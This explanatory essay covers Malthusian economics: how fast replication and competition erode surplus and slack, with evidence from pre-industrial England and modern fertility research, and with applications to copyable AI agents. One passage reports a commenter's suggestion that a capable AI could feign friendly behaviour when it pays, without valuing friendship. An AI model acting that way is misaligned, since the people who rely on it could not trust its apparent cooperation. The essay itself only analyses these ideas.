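# How competition among fast-replicating agents can use up the gains from growth

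## The claim and the terms it uses

Economic growth can leave people and firms with more than they need to survive. According to an old argument in economics, which writers on artificial intelligence and the far future have revived since the 1990s, this surplus is temporary. If agents can multiply or newcomers can enter freely, their numbers and rivalry grow until little or nothing is left over, and the faster they can multiply, the sooner this happens. An agent here is anything that gathers resources and spends them, such as a family, a firm, a state, or a program that earns money by doing work. Programs matter to the argument because they can be copied in minutes, while a human worker takes some twenty years to raise.

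### A valley whose harvest doubles

Suppose a farming valley has 100 families, and each needs ten sacks of grain a year to feed itself and raise enough children to replace the parents. The valley yields 1,000 sacks a year, so each family has exactly what it needs. Ten sacks per family is the valley's *subsistence* income, the income at which a population neither grows nor shrinks. People at subsistence need not be hungry or dressed in rags. If no couple in the valley would have children before they owned a piano, subsistence would include the price of a piano. For software, subsistence is the cost of the hardware and energy that run it.

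Then the families dig an irrigation channel, and the harvest doubles. Each family now has twenty sacks, and ten of them are *surplus*, meaning resources beyond what it needs to keep going and replace itself. It can use them for a feast, a schoolteacher or an uncle who is too ill to work. *Slack* is the freedom to use surplus on things that don't help the family survive, grow or compete.

Well-fed families also raise more children. Suppose the number of families can grow by 2% a year, which is the valley's *replication rate*. At that rate, 100 families would become 200 in 35 years, but doubling takes somewhat longer because growth slows as each family's share nears ten sacks.

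| | Families | Harvest in sacks | Sacks per family | Surplus per family | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the channel | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Just after it opens | 100 | 2,000 | 20 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Half-way | 150 | 2,000 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 500 |
| At the end | 200 | 2,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The channel still works and the harvest is still double, yet each family eats as its grandparents did before anyone dug.

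The example depends on two assumptions. The first is that extra workers add nothing to the harvest, because land is a *fixed factor*, an input that nobody can increase as the population grows. If more farmers could get a little more grain from the same fields, the population would level off at some number above 200. The second assumption, which matters more, is that the harvest doubled once and then stopped growing. If the villagers found ways to add 3% to the harvest every year while their numbers grew at 2%, each family would get richer for as long as both rates held. The claim therefore depends on whether output or population grows faster, and for the past two centuries output has grown faster.

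The economist Robin Hanson argues in *This is the Dream Time* (2009) that output can't outgrow population forever. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years, but the galaxy holds only about 10^70 atoms. People may come to value the same atoms more, but each atom would still have to yield 10^2930 times today's total income, which seems implausible.

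The arithmetic doesn't show how soon the gains will be used up. The historian Bret Devereaux, in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), points out that world population has risen more or less continuously since farming began. "Malthusian" comes from Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman and economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to outrun food. Devereaux concludes that the Malthusian long run "is so long that it almost doesn't matter", though he does find what he calls Malthusian interactions within particular regions. Rising numbers don't show that people were well off, since most could have lived close to subsistence while farming spread onto new land. Still, he is right that a ceiling nobody has reached in ten thousand years is a poor basis for predictions about the next hundred. Anyone who makes such predictions needs a reason to expect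 faster replication, and copying would provide one. If the valley's families could double their number in a month, then one month after the channel opened they would be back at ten sacks.

The last term is *selection*, a change in the make-up of a population because some heritable types grow faster than others. Suppose 95 of the families like their twenty sacks and agree to have only enough children to replace themselves. The other five skip the feasts and grow at 2% a year. After about 150 years the five have become 105, the valley has its 200 families, and everyone is back at ten sacks. From then on, a family that holds a feast has too little left to replace itself, and the feasting families start to die out. Heritability matters because if most children of the five families grew up and joined the feasts, the takeover would slow down or never happen.

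### Why it matters whether the surplus lasts

Many people who welcome growth hope that once a society can afford to, it will pay for things that markets and performance measures neglect. Markets supply too little clean air because nobody can charge for breathing it. A hospital that a ministry rates on its waiting times has reason to neglect whatever waiting times don't measure. Prices and performance measures also give little weight to leisure, and to people who will never be able to repay the care they get.

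That requires slack, which wealth alone doesn't guarantee. A firm may earn a large profit and still have to spend all of it on the next factory to keep its customers.

Hanson's account of why people are generous in good times adds to the worry, because it implies that charity will fade when those times end. He writes that few physical goods last from good times into bad ones, while allies and a reputation do, so humans evolved to put more effort into leisure, medicine, charity and morals when times are good. He thinks that much of the medicine improves nobody's health, and he calls the present a "dreamtime", a brief rich era in which people can hold beliefs and behave in ways that don't help them survive or reproduce. The blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, likewise counts excess resources among the few restraints on *multipolar traps*, situations in which each competitor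 gains by sacrificing something that all of them value.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge disputes that slack deserves this credit. In the talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), he argues that agents with slack mostly drift, and that most directions of drift lead to strange results that nobody values much. He argues that kindness and love came from hard competition, because a group whose members cooperate beats individuals who fight each other. If he is right, a world without slack could keep much of what people care about. A reader commenting on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, replied that a sufficiently capable AI could work out when friendly behaviour is to its advantage and behave that way without valuing friendship at all.

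Millidge lists roughly equal power, repeated dealings and a memory for who cheated among the conditions under which cooperative values evolve. People too weak to return a favour or punish a slight do not meet those conditions, yet the hope was that rich societies would care for them.

### Three ways to lose it

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate three processes. Alexander's essay, for example, uses a single name for overpopulation, cut-throat industries and arms races.

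The simplest way for competition to use up the gains from growth is for more agents to share the same resources, as when 200 families live on a harvest that used to feed 100 families well. This happens only if the agents reproduce or someone copies them, and if their number grows faster than the resource.

Rivals can also bid or spend profits away, even if the population doesn't grow. Suppose one family owns the valley's only mill, and the tolls bring in 100 sacks a year more than it takes to keep the mill running. Economists call such income *rent*, meaning whatever a resource or firm earns above what is needed to keep it in its present use. (A tenant's rent is a different thing, though the two can overlap.) A neighbour sees the 100 sacks and builds a second mill, and the two undercut each other until the tolls barely cover costs. Suppose instead that the local lord allows only one mill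 and chooses the miller each year. Ten families may then each spend ten sacks a year trying to win his favour, which uses up all 100 sacks.

Selection is the third process, and at first it doesn't involve any shortage. For most of those 150 years the feasting families had plenty, and lost ground only relative to the five that put everything into growth. The same can happen among firms, without any births, if a miller who reinvests every sack acquires many mills while a miller who endows a school still has one. Selection can therefore remove slack long before it removes surplus. If rich millers dare not spend a sack on anything but mills, none of the valley's large surplus will go to the ill uncle.

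A reply that works for one of these processes may not work for another. Richer nations have fewer children, which demographers call the demographic transition. This is a good reply to a forecast that today's families will soon breed their way back to subsistence, but it doesn't apply to mills. Hanson knows about the transition and answers that groups such as the Hutterites and the Mormons still grow much faster than their neighbours, so over the long run they will outgrow the economy unless "strong central controls" prevent it. This is an argument from selection, and whether it holds depends on how many of the children keep their parents' way of life.

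### Where the surplus goes

"Competition eats up the gains" can describe three quite different states of the world.

In the valley with 200 families, surplus per family has fallen to zero, but nobody has wasted any grain, since the same 2,000 sacks now keep twice as many people alive. Whether that is a loss depends on how one compares fewer comfortable lives with more lives at subsistence, and people who have thought hard about this disagree. Hanson expects most distant descendants to live near subsistence but also to be "basically happy".

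The surplus may instead go to someone else. Suppose a landlord owns the valley's 150 plots, and slightly more than 150 families want one. A tenant who asks to keep more than ten sacks is replaced by a family that will accept ten. The tenants live at subsistence and their numbers stop growing, while 500 sacks a year go to the landlord. Anyone who looked only at the tenants would think the gains from the channel had vanished.

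The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a shift of this sort. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The essay argues that AI which replaces labour makes people matter less to production and makes factories and data centres matter more. This, it argues, gives societies less incentive to care about people and makes those who already hold power harder to dislodge. Output could still be enormous. A shift in who gets the gains can also benefit many people. When the second mill opens, the first miller's 100 sacks pass to everyone who has grain to grind, and most people would call that competition working as it should.

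Competitors can also destroy the surplus. Imagine that the upper and lower halves of the valley come to distrust each other, and each spends 250 sacks of grain a year on guards. The guards eat the grain, but the valley loses the work they could have done on roads or roofs, and neither half is safer than if both had stayed unarmed. Contests for a privilege can either transfer the surplus or destroy it. If families court the lord by bringing him grain, he can still eat it, but if they spend their days queuing at his gate, the work they could have done in that time is lost.

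Each of the three processes can have more than one outcome. Population growth lowers the surplus per family when the families own the land, and shifts part of the surplus to a landlord when they don't. Rivalry over profits can benefit customers or use up the profits in the contest itself. Whether the surplus can be recovered depends on where it went. A tax can reach the 500 sacks in the landlord's granary, and a truce can free the guards for other work. Neither can recover grain that a hundred additional families have already eaten. The only remedy in that case is to have fewer families or to keep the harvest growing faster than the number of families.

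### From Malthus to the debates about AI

Malthus wrote about people and farmland. In the 1990s Hanson applied the argument to *emulations*, software copies of particular human brains that would behave like the originals and could multiply as fast as anyone could build computers for them. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether competition might come to favour minds that had lost play, pleasure and even consciousness. One remedy he considered was a *singleton*, his term for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level.

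Alexander's 2014 essay brought these worries to a wider readership and named them Moloch, after the god of child sacrifice in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that he assumes completely selfish agents, and suggests that niceness can win if they are 95% selfish instead. This is a fair objection when people choose how to act. It is weaker when selection is at work, because selection reduces the remaining 5% of generosity unless being generous helps agents replicate at least as much as it hinders them.

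In *Dreamtime Drift* (2024), Hanson revisited his earlier essay and admitted that he had given little thought to how hard and painful a return of selection pressure might be. By then the discussion had largely turned to AI. Batu El and James Zou borrowed Alexander's Moloch for a paper about competing AI agents (Language Log, *"Moloch's bargain"?*).

The debate also covers competition between states. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes two opposing talks from 2025. Morgan MacInnes, presenting work with Allan Dafoe, argued from past episodes that technological competition can push states to cut the protections they give their own citizens. Liam Patell responded with a model from evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how successful strategies spread. In his model, citizens can keep their welfare under certain conditions, such as when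 only two states compete.

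## How population growth returns incomes to subsistence

In the valley whose harvest doubled, an extra farmer added nothing to the harvest. On most real land an extra pair of hands does add something, though less than the pair before it, because everyone then has less ground to work. Economists often write this as

y = A(X/L)^a

where y is income per head, L is the number of people, and X is the amount of the fixed factor, which in a farming society is land. A stands for technology in a broad sense that takes in seeds, tools, drainage and know-how. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much crowding hurts. It is also the fixed factor's share of output, the part of the harvest that landowners would collect as rent in a competitive market. Workers who own no land earn the remaining 1 − a of y, so their wages rise and fall in step with it.

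Suppose a is 0.5. If the population doubles on the same land, the total harvest rises by 41%, so each person has 29% less than before. For small changes, 1% more people lowers income per head by a%, and 1% better technology raises it by 1%. (In the valley a was 1, which is why twice as many families each got half as much.)

The other half of the model runs from income back to population:

n = k·ln(y/y∗)

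Here n is the yearly growth rate of the population, y∗ is subsistence income and ln is the natural logarithm. When income equals subsistence, the logarithm is zero and the population is constant. Below subsistence, the population shrinks. Above subsistence, each doubling of income adds the same amount to yearly growth, which is 0.6 percentage points when k = 0.0087. This value of k and a = 0.5 are both close to the estimates for pre-industrial England from one version of the model in *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021).

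### Where income comes to rest

Suppose technology improves at a steady rate g every year. Write z for ln(y/y∗), which is zero at subsistence and about 0.69 when income is double subsistence. Better technology pushes z up by g a year. Population growth pushes it down by a times n, and since n equals k·z, the yearly change in z is

g − a·k·z

The richer people are, the faster their numbers grow and the harder the downward push. Income stops changing when the two pushes are equal, which happens at

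ln(y/y∗) = g/(a·k)

If technology stands still, g is zero and income returns to subsistence. If technology improves by 0.1% a year, then with a = 0.5 and k = 0.0087 the right-hand side is 0.23, and income settles about 26% above subsistence. The population keeps growing by 0.2% a year indefinitely, and each year's improvement is just enough to support the added people at the existing income.

The same equation gives the speed. Each year the gap between income and its resting place, measured in logarithms, closes by a fraction a·k, here 0.435%. Half of it is therefore gone after ln2/(a·k) years, which comes to about 160. If the valley's a were 0.5, the gains from its irrigation channel would fade like this:

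| Years after the channel opens | Families | Harvest in sacks | Sacks per family | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2,000 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 160 | 200 | 2,828 | 14.1 | 828 |
| 320 | 283 | 3,364 | 11.9 | 535 |
| 480 | 336 | 3,668 | 10.9 | 304 |
| In the end | 400 | 4,000 | 10 | 0 |

The valley now ends up with 400 families instead of 200, and it takes far longer to reach that number. Nearly five centuries after the digging, each family still has almost a sack more than it needs.

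### When income escapes

The formula lets population growth rise without limit as people get richer, but human biology limits it, since a pregnancy takes nine months and a child takes many years to become a parent. A rough guess at the ceiling is 3% a year, which would double a population about every 23 years. Population growth at that rate lowers income per head by 0.5 × 3%, or 1.5%, a year. If technology improves faster than 1.5% a year, income per head grows for as long as that improvement lasts. In general, income can keep growing despite the fastest possible population growth only if g, the rate of technological improvement, is greater than a (0.5 here) times the highest possible replication rate.

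A society that falls short of this condition need not be poor. If technology improves by 1% a year, then by the formula, income is ten times subsistence while the population grows by 2% a year. But if that improvement stopped, income would fall to about three times subsistence within 160 years. The same formulas apply to software, but the number of software copies can grow far faster than 3% a year, so escape would require far faster technological growth.

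### What subsistence can include

The model depends on richer people having more surviving children. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, derive this from the choices of parents who value both their own consumption and the number of their children. These parents spend a fixed share of their income on raising children. Income then settles at the level where that share pays for just enough children to replace the parents. For simplicity, each child in their model has a single parent, so replacement means one child per parent. If raising a child costs four sacks and a parent spends a third of his income on children, income settles at twelve sacks. If custom comes to require schooling and the cost rises to eight sacks, income settles at twenty-four.

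Malthus knew that people limit births on purpose. He wrote of "preventive checks" such as late marriage, which lower the birth rate, and "positive checks" such as disease, war and extreme poverty, which raise the death rate. Both kinds raise the income at which a population stays constant. Bouscasse and colleagues treat hygiene, the marriage rate, contraception and the level of violence as factors outside their model that set the subsistence wage. A filthy, violent society can therefore be richer per head than a clean, peaceful one with the same fields and tools, because fewer survivors share the land.

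Because subsistence can include even a piano, incomes well above bare survival don't refute the model, but this also makes the model harder to test. If y∗ can be anything, any income can count as subsistence, and the claim that incomes return to it has content only if y∗ stays fixed while income changes. Marriage customs might well change after a few generations of good harvests. If they did, part of the gain could become permanent, even though the population had stopped growing, as Malthus expected.

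### Technology and crowding before 1500

The model predicts that better technology and better land made pre-industrial societies more crowded but no richer. Ashraf and Galor tested this by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Large populations may also invent more, so population growth could be a cause of better technology as well as a result of it. They therefore used the number of years since most people in a territory took up farming as a stand-in for technology, reasoning that early farming societies could support specialists and so got a head start in writing, science and statecraft. They measured land quality by how much of the land is arable and how well its soil and climate suit crops. They also controlled for continent, latitude, and access to coasts and rivers.

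Across 147 countries, a 1% longer history of farming was associated with a 1.09% higher population density in 1500. Income figures exist for only 31 of those countries, so Ashraf and Galor used that smaller group to compare farming history with both population density and income.

| In 1500, with 1% more of | Population density was higher by | Income per head was higher by |
|---|---|---|
| Years since farming began | 1.34% | 0.16% |
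| Land productivity | 0.58% | 0.04% |

Both effects on density are statistically significant, but neither effect on income is. The results are much the same for the years 1 and 1000.

Some hidden trait of a society might have led it both to farm early and to become densely populated later. To address this, Ashraf and Galor predicted when farming began in each region from the number of wild plants and animals suitable for domestication that lived there in prehistory. In a sample of 96 countries, the estimated effect on population density in 1500 then rose to about 2.1% for each 1% increase in the time since farming began. They had too few income figures to do the same for income. They also looked at changes over time, and found that advances in technology between 1000 BCE and the year 1 led to denser populations over the following thousand years, with little change in incomes.

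This is good evidence that better technology mostly raised population. It is weaker evidence that technology didn't raise living standards at all, because with 31 countries the margin of error is wide. On the central estimates, a country with twice as long a history of farming would have been two and a half times as densely populated and 12% richer. But the data can't rule out an income effect of about 0.4% for each 1% increase in the length of that history, which would have made the country about a third richer.

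The figures are also doubtful. Most of the population numbers come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas. The economic historian Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls its estimates for years before 1500 "little more than guesses" for most countries. Random errors would tend to blur the pattern, but guesses based on the assumption that advanced societies must have been populous would help to create it. Ashraf and Galor report that their density results hold up with population estimates by Angus Maddison, whose work is also their source for incomes.

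Maddison's income figures raise a similar worry. If he filled gaps by assuming that everyone before 1500 was about equally poor, a test that finds equal poverty only reproduces his assumption. Ashraf and Galor gave less weight to countries that share an identical income figure, where such gap-filling is most likely, and the income effects stayed small. This check helps, but the income figures for the year 1000 are still conjectures.

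### England after the Black Death

England offers a better test because it has six centuries of wage and population records. Bouscasse and colleagues used population estimates and the price-adjusted wages of unskilled building workers, both averaged by decade from 1250 to the 1860s. The population estimates are based on manor records and tithing payments before 1540 and on fuller sources afterwards.

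The Black Death of 1348 was close to an experiment because it killed people without damaging fields or tools, and its arrival had little to do with English wages. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it cut the population by 32%. More outbreaks followed, and England's population fell by half between 1300 and 1450. A labourer's daily pay rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440. From 1450 to 1600, the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630, England had almost exactly the same population and real wage as in 1300.

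If technology had improved much between 1300 and 1630, the same number of people on the same land would have earned more in 1630. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity growth was zero until about 1600, so nearly all of the great rise and fall in wages came from changes in the number of workers. To measure the effect of crowding, they compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a 1351 law, the Statute of Labourers, was meant to hold wages at their old level. For each 1% fall in population, wages rose by about 0.7%, which corresponds to an a of 0.7 in the simple formula.

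The plague's survivors seem to have taken part of their gain as free time. In a series by the historians Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, the daily wage rose by 161% after the plague but yearly income rose by only 70%, which implies that labourers worked about a third fewer days a year. This slack had disappeared by the early seventeenth century, when people were working as many days as before the plague.

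So crowding lowers wages. Whether high wages make a population grow is much less certain. Bouscasse and colleagues produced two estimates of this response:

| | Assuming constant working days | Using the Humphries and Weisdorf series |
|---|---|---|
| Extra population growth per decade when income doubles | about 3 percentage points or less | about 6 percentage points |
| Could the true response be zero? | Yes | Probably not |
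| Time for half of a shock to fade | 354 years | 116 years |

The worked example above uses the k in the right-hand column. Its half-life is 160 years rather than 116 because the full model also includes capital, such as buildings and tools, which grows and shrinks with output and makes income more sensitive to crowding. Bouscasse and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 107 and 431 years.

The force is weak in both estimates. The stronger estimate, the only one that clearly differs from zero, depends on a series that other historians dispute because some indirect evidence suggests that working days changed only modestly. Bouscasse and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the weak response. Births and deaths may not have been very sensitive to modest changes in income, or parents with more money may have spent it on each child's upbringing instead of having more children.

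Even if population responds only weakly to income, it can grow a lot when incomes stay high for long enough. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. When Bouscasse and colleagues used the actual incomes of those years in the version of their model with changing workdays, it reproduced most of this increase. Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, even though productivity was rising. Friedrich Engels blamed employers for keeping the gains from early industry, but Bouscasse and colleagues think wages stagnated because the number of workers grew, and each additional worker lowered what the next one could earn.

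### The historians' objections

In *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, Devereaux objects to using the Malthusian model to dismiss the effect of institutions on living standards. When he argues that ordinary people lived better under the Roman Empire than in Sparta, readers reply that institutions can't have mattered, because a better-run society would soon have had more people who were just as miserable. He answers that pre-industrial populations grew so slowly that a plague, an invasion or a new technique usually arrived before growth had used up the gains.

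The English estimates support him. If half of a gain remains after one to three centuries, a good government or a better plough can improve the lives of many generations. Steady progress strengthens the case because, by the formula, technology that improves by just 0.3% a year doubles the income at which a society settles. Bouscasse and colleagues get the same result from their fuller model, and they use it to explain how the long prosperity of Song China or the Dutch Republic could be consistent with Malthusian theory. They expect wages to fall back once progress falters, but over several centuries.

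Devereaux's argument from the steady rise of world population is weaker, because population can keep rising while incomes stay close to subsistence if the limit on population rises slowly. Bouscasse and colleagues quote estimates that world population grew by 0.6% per decade between 1200 and 1500. If population in the rest of the world responded to income as it did in England, with a k of 0.0087, growth that slow implies that average income was only about 7% above the level at which population would have stopped growing.

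Devereaux's argument about the causes of death is stronger. He points out that the great population collapses came from disease, which spread along trade routes and through crowded cities, whereas in the simplest version of Malthus a population outgrows its food and hunger reduces it. He doubts that the Black Death would have been much milder if Europe had had 10% or 15% fewer people. The rise in wages after a plague is therefore evidence that land was scarce, but not that scarcity kept the population down.

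Another objection is that the model treats income as a single thing. If better farming lets a valley feed more people without needing more farmers, the additional people can make pots or build aqueducts. Devereaux compares two families that each get 3,000 calories a day. One lives in a mud hut without pottery, while the other has a tiled roof, good crockery and clean water. They are equally well off by a measure that counts only food, but anyone would prefer to live as the second family does.

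In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, Morris (2022) notes that Malthus warned his readers not to confuse food with "wrought commodities", since demand can increase the supply of manufactured goods more easily than the supply of food. Morris tries to measure this difference. He infers from skeletons that diet and health were typically no better around 1500 than in 4000 BCE, but he estimates from excavated houses that people's stock of manufactured comforts roughly tripled over the same period. He uses this to argue against the economic historian Gregory Clark, who wrote that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person of 100,000 BCE.

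Morris's tripling is his own estimate, and spread over some 5,500 years it comes to about 0.02% a year, too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime. It still affects what we can conclude from the model. Population growth responds to things that help people marry earlier or keep more of their children alive. Goods such as glazed jugs do neither, so gains in them can build up for thousands of years while grain per person stays the same. A society can therefore have a subsistence diet and still have a surplus of other things. The size of that surplus depends partly on who decides what the people released from farming will make. In most of these societies, as Devereaux says, the elite decided, and many of those people ended up fighting wars or building monuments.

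The model's account of crowding holds up well against these objections. With technology and land unchanged, a larger population meant less income per person, and England's wages followed that pattern for three centuries. The evidence also supports the broader claim that, before 1500, better technology mostly led to more people. The objections do rule out the "iron law" that wages stay at a bare minimum everywhere and that every improvement is cancelled within a generation or two. The return to subsistence was slow even where the evidence for it is best, and its speed depended on how people used higher incomes, which can change. In the late nineteenth century, the link between income and fertility turned negative, so a formula with a positive k no longer described how people behaved.

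## Why incomes have stayed above subsistence since 1800

Much of the world left the Malthusian pattern because output began to grow faster than people could multiply and because, from the late nineteenth century, richer populations began to have fewer children instead of more.

Hanson writes in *Our Big Oops*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the world economy has doubled faster than every twenty years for well over a century. That is growth of at least 3.5% a year. A whole human population could hardly grow by more than 3% a year, and actual growth is far slower. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, an average of about 0.4% a year. If output kept doubling every twenty years until then, income per head would be more than six times today's level.

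The average woman has about 2.3 children, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. A population needs roughly 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people* (2026) reports that 131 of the 237 countries and areas the UN tracks are below that level, and that they contain about 68% of the world's people.

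World fertility may also have fallen below the replacement rate. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that world fertility in 2026 is at most 2.19 and that the replacement rate is 2.20. They admit that measurement error could explain so small a gap. They expect the population to peak at about nine billion around 2056, almost thirty years earlier than in the UN's main projection. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80% chance that the population will peak this century, up from the UN's estimate of about 30% a decade earlier.

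If births in the Malthusian model rise with income at first and then fall, there can be two incomes at which the population holds steady. The lower one is subsistence in Malthus's sense, where people can't afford more children. At the higher one, they don't want more. A country above the higher income has a shrinking population and so more land per person, which raises income further above subsistence even if technology doesn't change.

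### Why richer people have fewer children

*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) lists several explanations from economists and notes that the causes remain in dispute. One is that women entered paid work, so an hour spent on a child now costs an hour's wages. Raising a child therefore becomes more expensive as the family's income rises. Another is that parents choose how much to spend on each child as well as how many to have. A fourth child costs far more for parents who want every child to go to university than it did for parents who sent their children to work in the fields at ten.

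Lower child mortality must also have helped reduce births, because parents who want two surviving children no longer need four births. But it is a weaker explanation for the fall in the number of surviving children. Contraception helps couples have the number of children they want, but it doesn't explain why they want so few.

Income alone can't explain the recent fertility figures. Fertility in 2025 was 0.87 in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.51 in Mexico, none of which is among the richest countries. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick looked at housing costs, economic uncertainty, government policy, social norms and smartphones, and found none of them sufficient to explain a decline this large. They speculate that modern societies keep making it harder to have a large family and easier to have no children. If they are right, slower growth wouldn't necessarily raise births, because a rich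 country that stopped growing could still have the long schooling and demanding careers that keep families small.

### The dreamtime

Hanson took the title of *This is the Dream Time* from the Aboriginal Australian belief in a dreamtime whose events set society's values and laws. The essay compares our long past in hunting bands with the present and with a distant future in which our descendants have spread across space and redesigned their minds and bodies. He expects that future to have more in common with the past than with the present.

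Prehistoric hunters lived near subsistence, in a vast and fragmented world where economies grew slowly and distant cultures rarely met. Hanson expects our distant descendants to live similarly. He thinks growth will be slow again because people will have discovered nearly everything worth knowing, and that coordinating the whole of civilisation will be far harder than it is today. If people are still as free to have children as they are now, he expects population to grow until incomes fall back to near subsistence.

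Hanson's account of false beliefs depends on this poverty. He argues that hunters' many false beliefs seldom did them much harm, because their behaviour suited the world they lived in. Modern people have wealth to cushion their mistakes. In the valley, a family with twenty sacks of grain can give eight a year to a healer whose cures do nothing, and still raise its children. A family with ten sacks that gave away eight would die out, and the belief in the healer might disappear too.

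Hanson gives other reasons why people now go astray so easily. Knowledge has changed the world so quickly that almost anything seems possible. People evolved to display loyalty and good character, and that urge now shapes their politics even though it no longer suits the world they live in. He thinks abstract reasoning evolved more for impressing others than for getting things right, yet people now need it to solve practical global problems. They also spend much of the day with music, stories and arguments by professionals who are far more persuasive than anyone their distant ancestors heard.

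He imagines our descendants shaking their heads most at the demographic transition, because wealth gave people an unusual opportunity to reproduce and they "took far less than full advantage" of it. But some groups do use the opportunity, and he expects the era to end once they have outgrown the economy, with incomes falling until mistakes have serious consequences again. He allows that choices made during the dreamtime, such as those about nuclear weapons or "rampaging robots", could permanently change what our descendants are able to do.

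The physical limit on growth is the strongest part of this argument, but it might not constrain growth for thousands of years, and its existence doesn't show that people will multiply until they reach it. A commenter on the essay doubted that everyone would stay free to have children, since rulers tend to restrict reproduction where it causes them problems. Hanson's claim that fertile groups will take over is easier to test, because demographers have data on whether children from large families also have large families.

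### Whether large families lead to more large families

Suppose five women have 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 children. The average woman has two children, but the average child grows up in a family with three, because larger families contain more of the children. If children copied their parents' family size exactly, the next generation of women would have three children each on average. Even if they copied it only slightly, the average would rise.

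Collins and Page built a population forecast on this effect. The UN's method assumes that once a country has been through the demographic transition, its fertility settles around a long-run average. They replaced that assumption with a formula known as the breeder's equation:

change in f per generation = h² × (θ − f)

Here f is the number of children the average woman has, θ is the size of the family in which the average child grows up, and h² is heritability, the proportion of the variation in family size that comes from genetic differences between people. They set h² at 0.3, the middle of the usual estimates. They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for random counts. In any Poisson distribution, θ is exactly one more than f, as it is among the five women. Fertility in these countries therefore rises by 0.3 births per woman in each thirty-year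 generation, whatever its starting level.

| Median forecast | UN method | With inherited fertility |
|---|---|---|
| Births per woman in 2095–2100, world | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Births per woman in 2095–2100, Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| Births per woman in 2095–2100, North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population in 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

In Danish twin studies, genes explained almost none of the variation in women's family size before the demographic transition, but as much as 40% to 50% during it. Natural selection ought to have already removed genes that reduce family size, but Collins and Page think the new environment made genetic differences matter that hadn't mattered before. For example, a mild dislike of babies has little effect on a woman's number of descendants until she has contraception and the option of a career.

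Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, found that children from small families got a better start, but that parents with few children still had fewer descendants over the generations. The better start did not lead to enough later births to make up for the smaller family.

Fertility has so far fallen, whereas the breeder's equation implies that it should rise. In an earlier working paper with Oliver Richards, quoted in First Things' *Fertility Is Going to Go Up*, Collins proposed that a recent rise in developed countries was the start of a broad return to above-replacement fertility. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find downward long-term trends in 219 of 236 countries and territories between 1950 and 2023. The average country lost about 0.062 births per woman a year, and they see no clear sign that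 the decline is levelling off. The breeder's equation implies a rise of only 0.01 a year. A decline six times as fast could hide the effect of selection, so the recent fall doesn't refute Collins and Page. It does count against their assumption that no new shock or lifestyle would reduce births further.

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist's *Correlations in fertility across generations* (2014) had already modelled how new lifestyles might keep fertility low. In their model, as Colleran's review *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016) describes it, people inherit a preference for a large or small family, but their behaviour also depends on the lifestyles they see around them. At the start, 80% of the population would prefer a small family. Once a low-fertility lifestyle appears, it spreads quickly through this majority and births fall. The minority who still want large families pass on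 their preference to more children and eventually dominate. Low fertility lasts only if new lifestyles keep appearing and win over people who resisted the earlier ones.

Collins and Page accept this but think the supply of such lifestyles may be running out. In developed countries, people already have almost complete control over births, child mortality is close to zero, and nearly as many women as men have jobs. Only something new could reduce births further. They mention that virtual reality might, and other candidates are easy to think of, so their argument is a weak reason to expect birth rates to recover soon.

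### Children who leave

Even without new lifestyles, high-fertility groups need not take over the population. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) show this in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, using a model that counts only women. High-fertility women have F daughters on average, and a share p of these daughters keep their mothers' way of life. If nobody joins from outside, the number of high-fertility women is multiplied by p × F each generation. When p × F is below one, the group shrinks, even though its women have more than enough daughters to replace themselves.

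In their numerical example, women of the fertile type have 1.2 daughters each and other women have 0.33. Eighty percent of the fertile women's daughters are also of the fertile type, compared with 25% of the other women's daughters. Daughters' family sizes therefore clearly correlate with their mothers', and in the long run about three-quarters of women are of the fertile type. Yet the population shrinks by about 1.3% per generation. If 85% of the fertile women's daughters were of the fertile type, it would grow by nearly 4% per generation. A correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes is therefore not enough to determine whether a population will grow or shrink.

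The correlation between parents' and children's family sizes may not be stable either. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France, after allowing for social background, the correlation was only half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s. Most earlier studies of developed countries had found it steady or growing.

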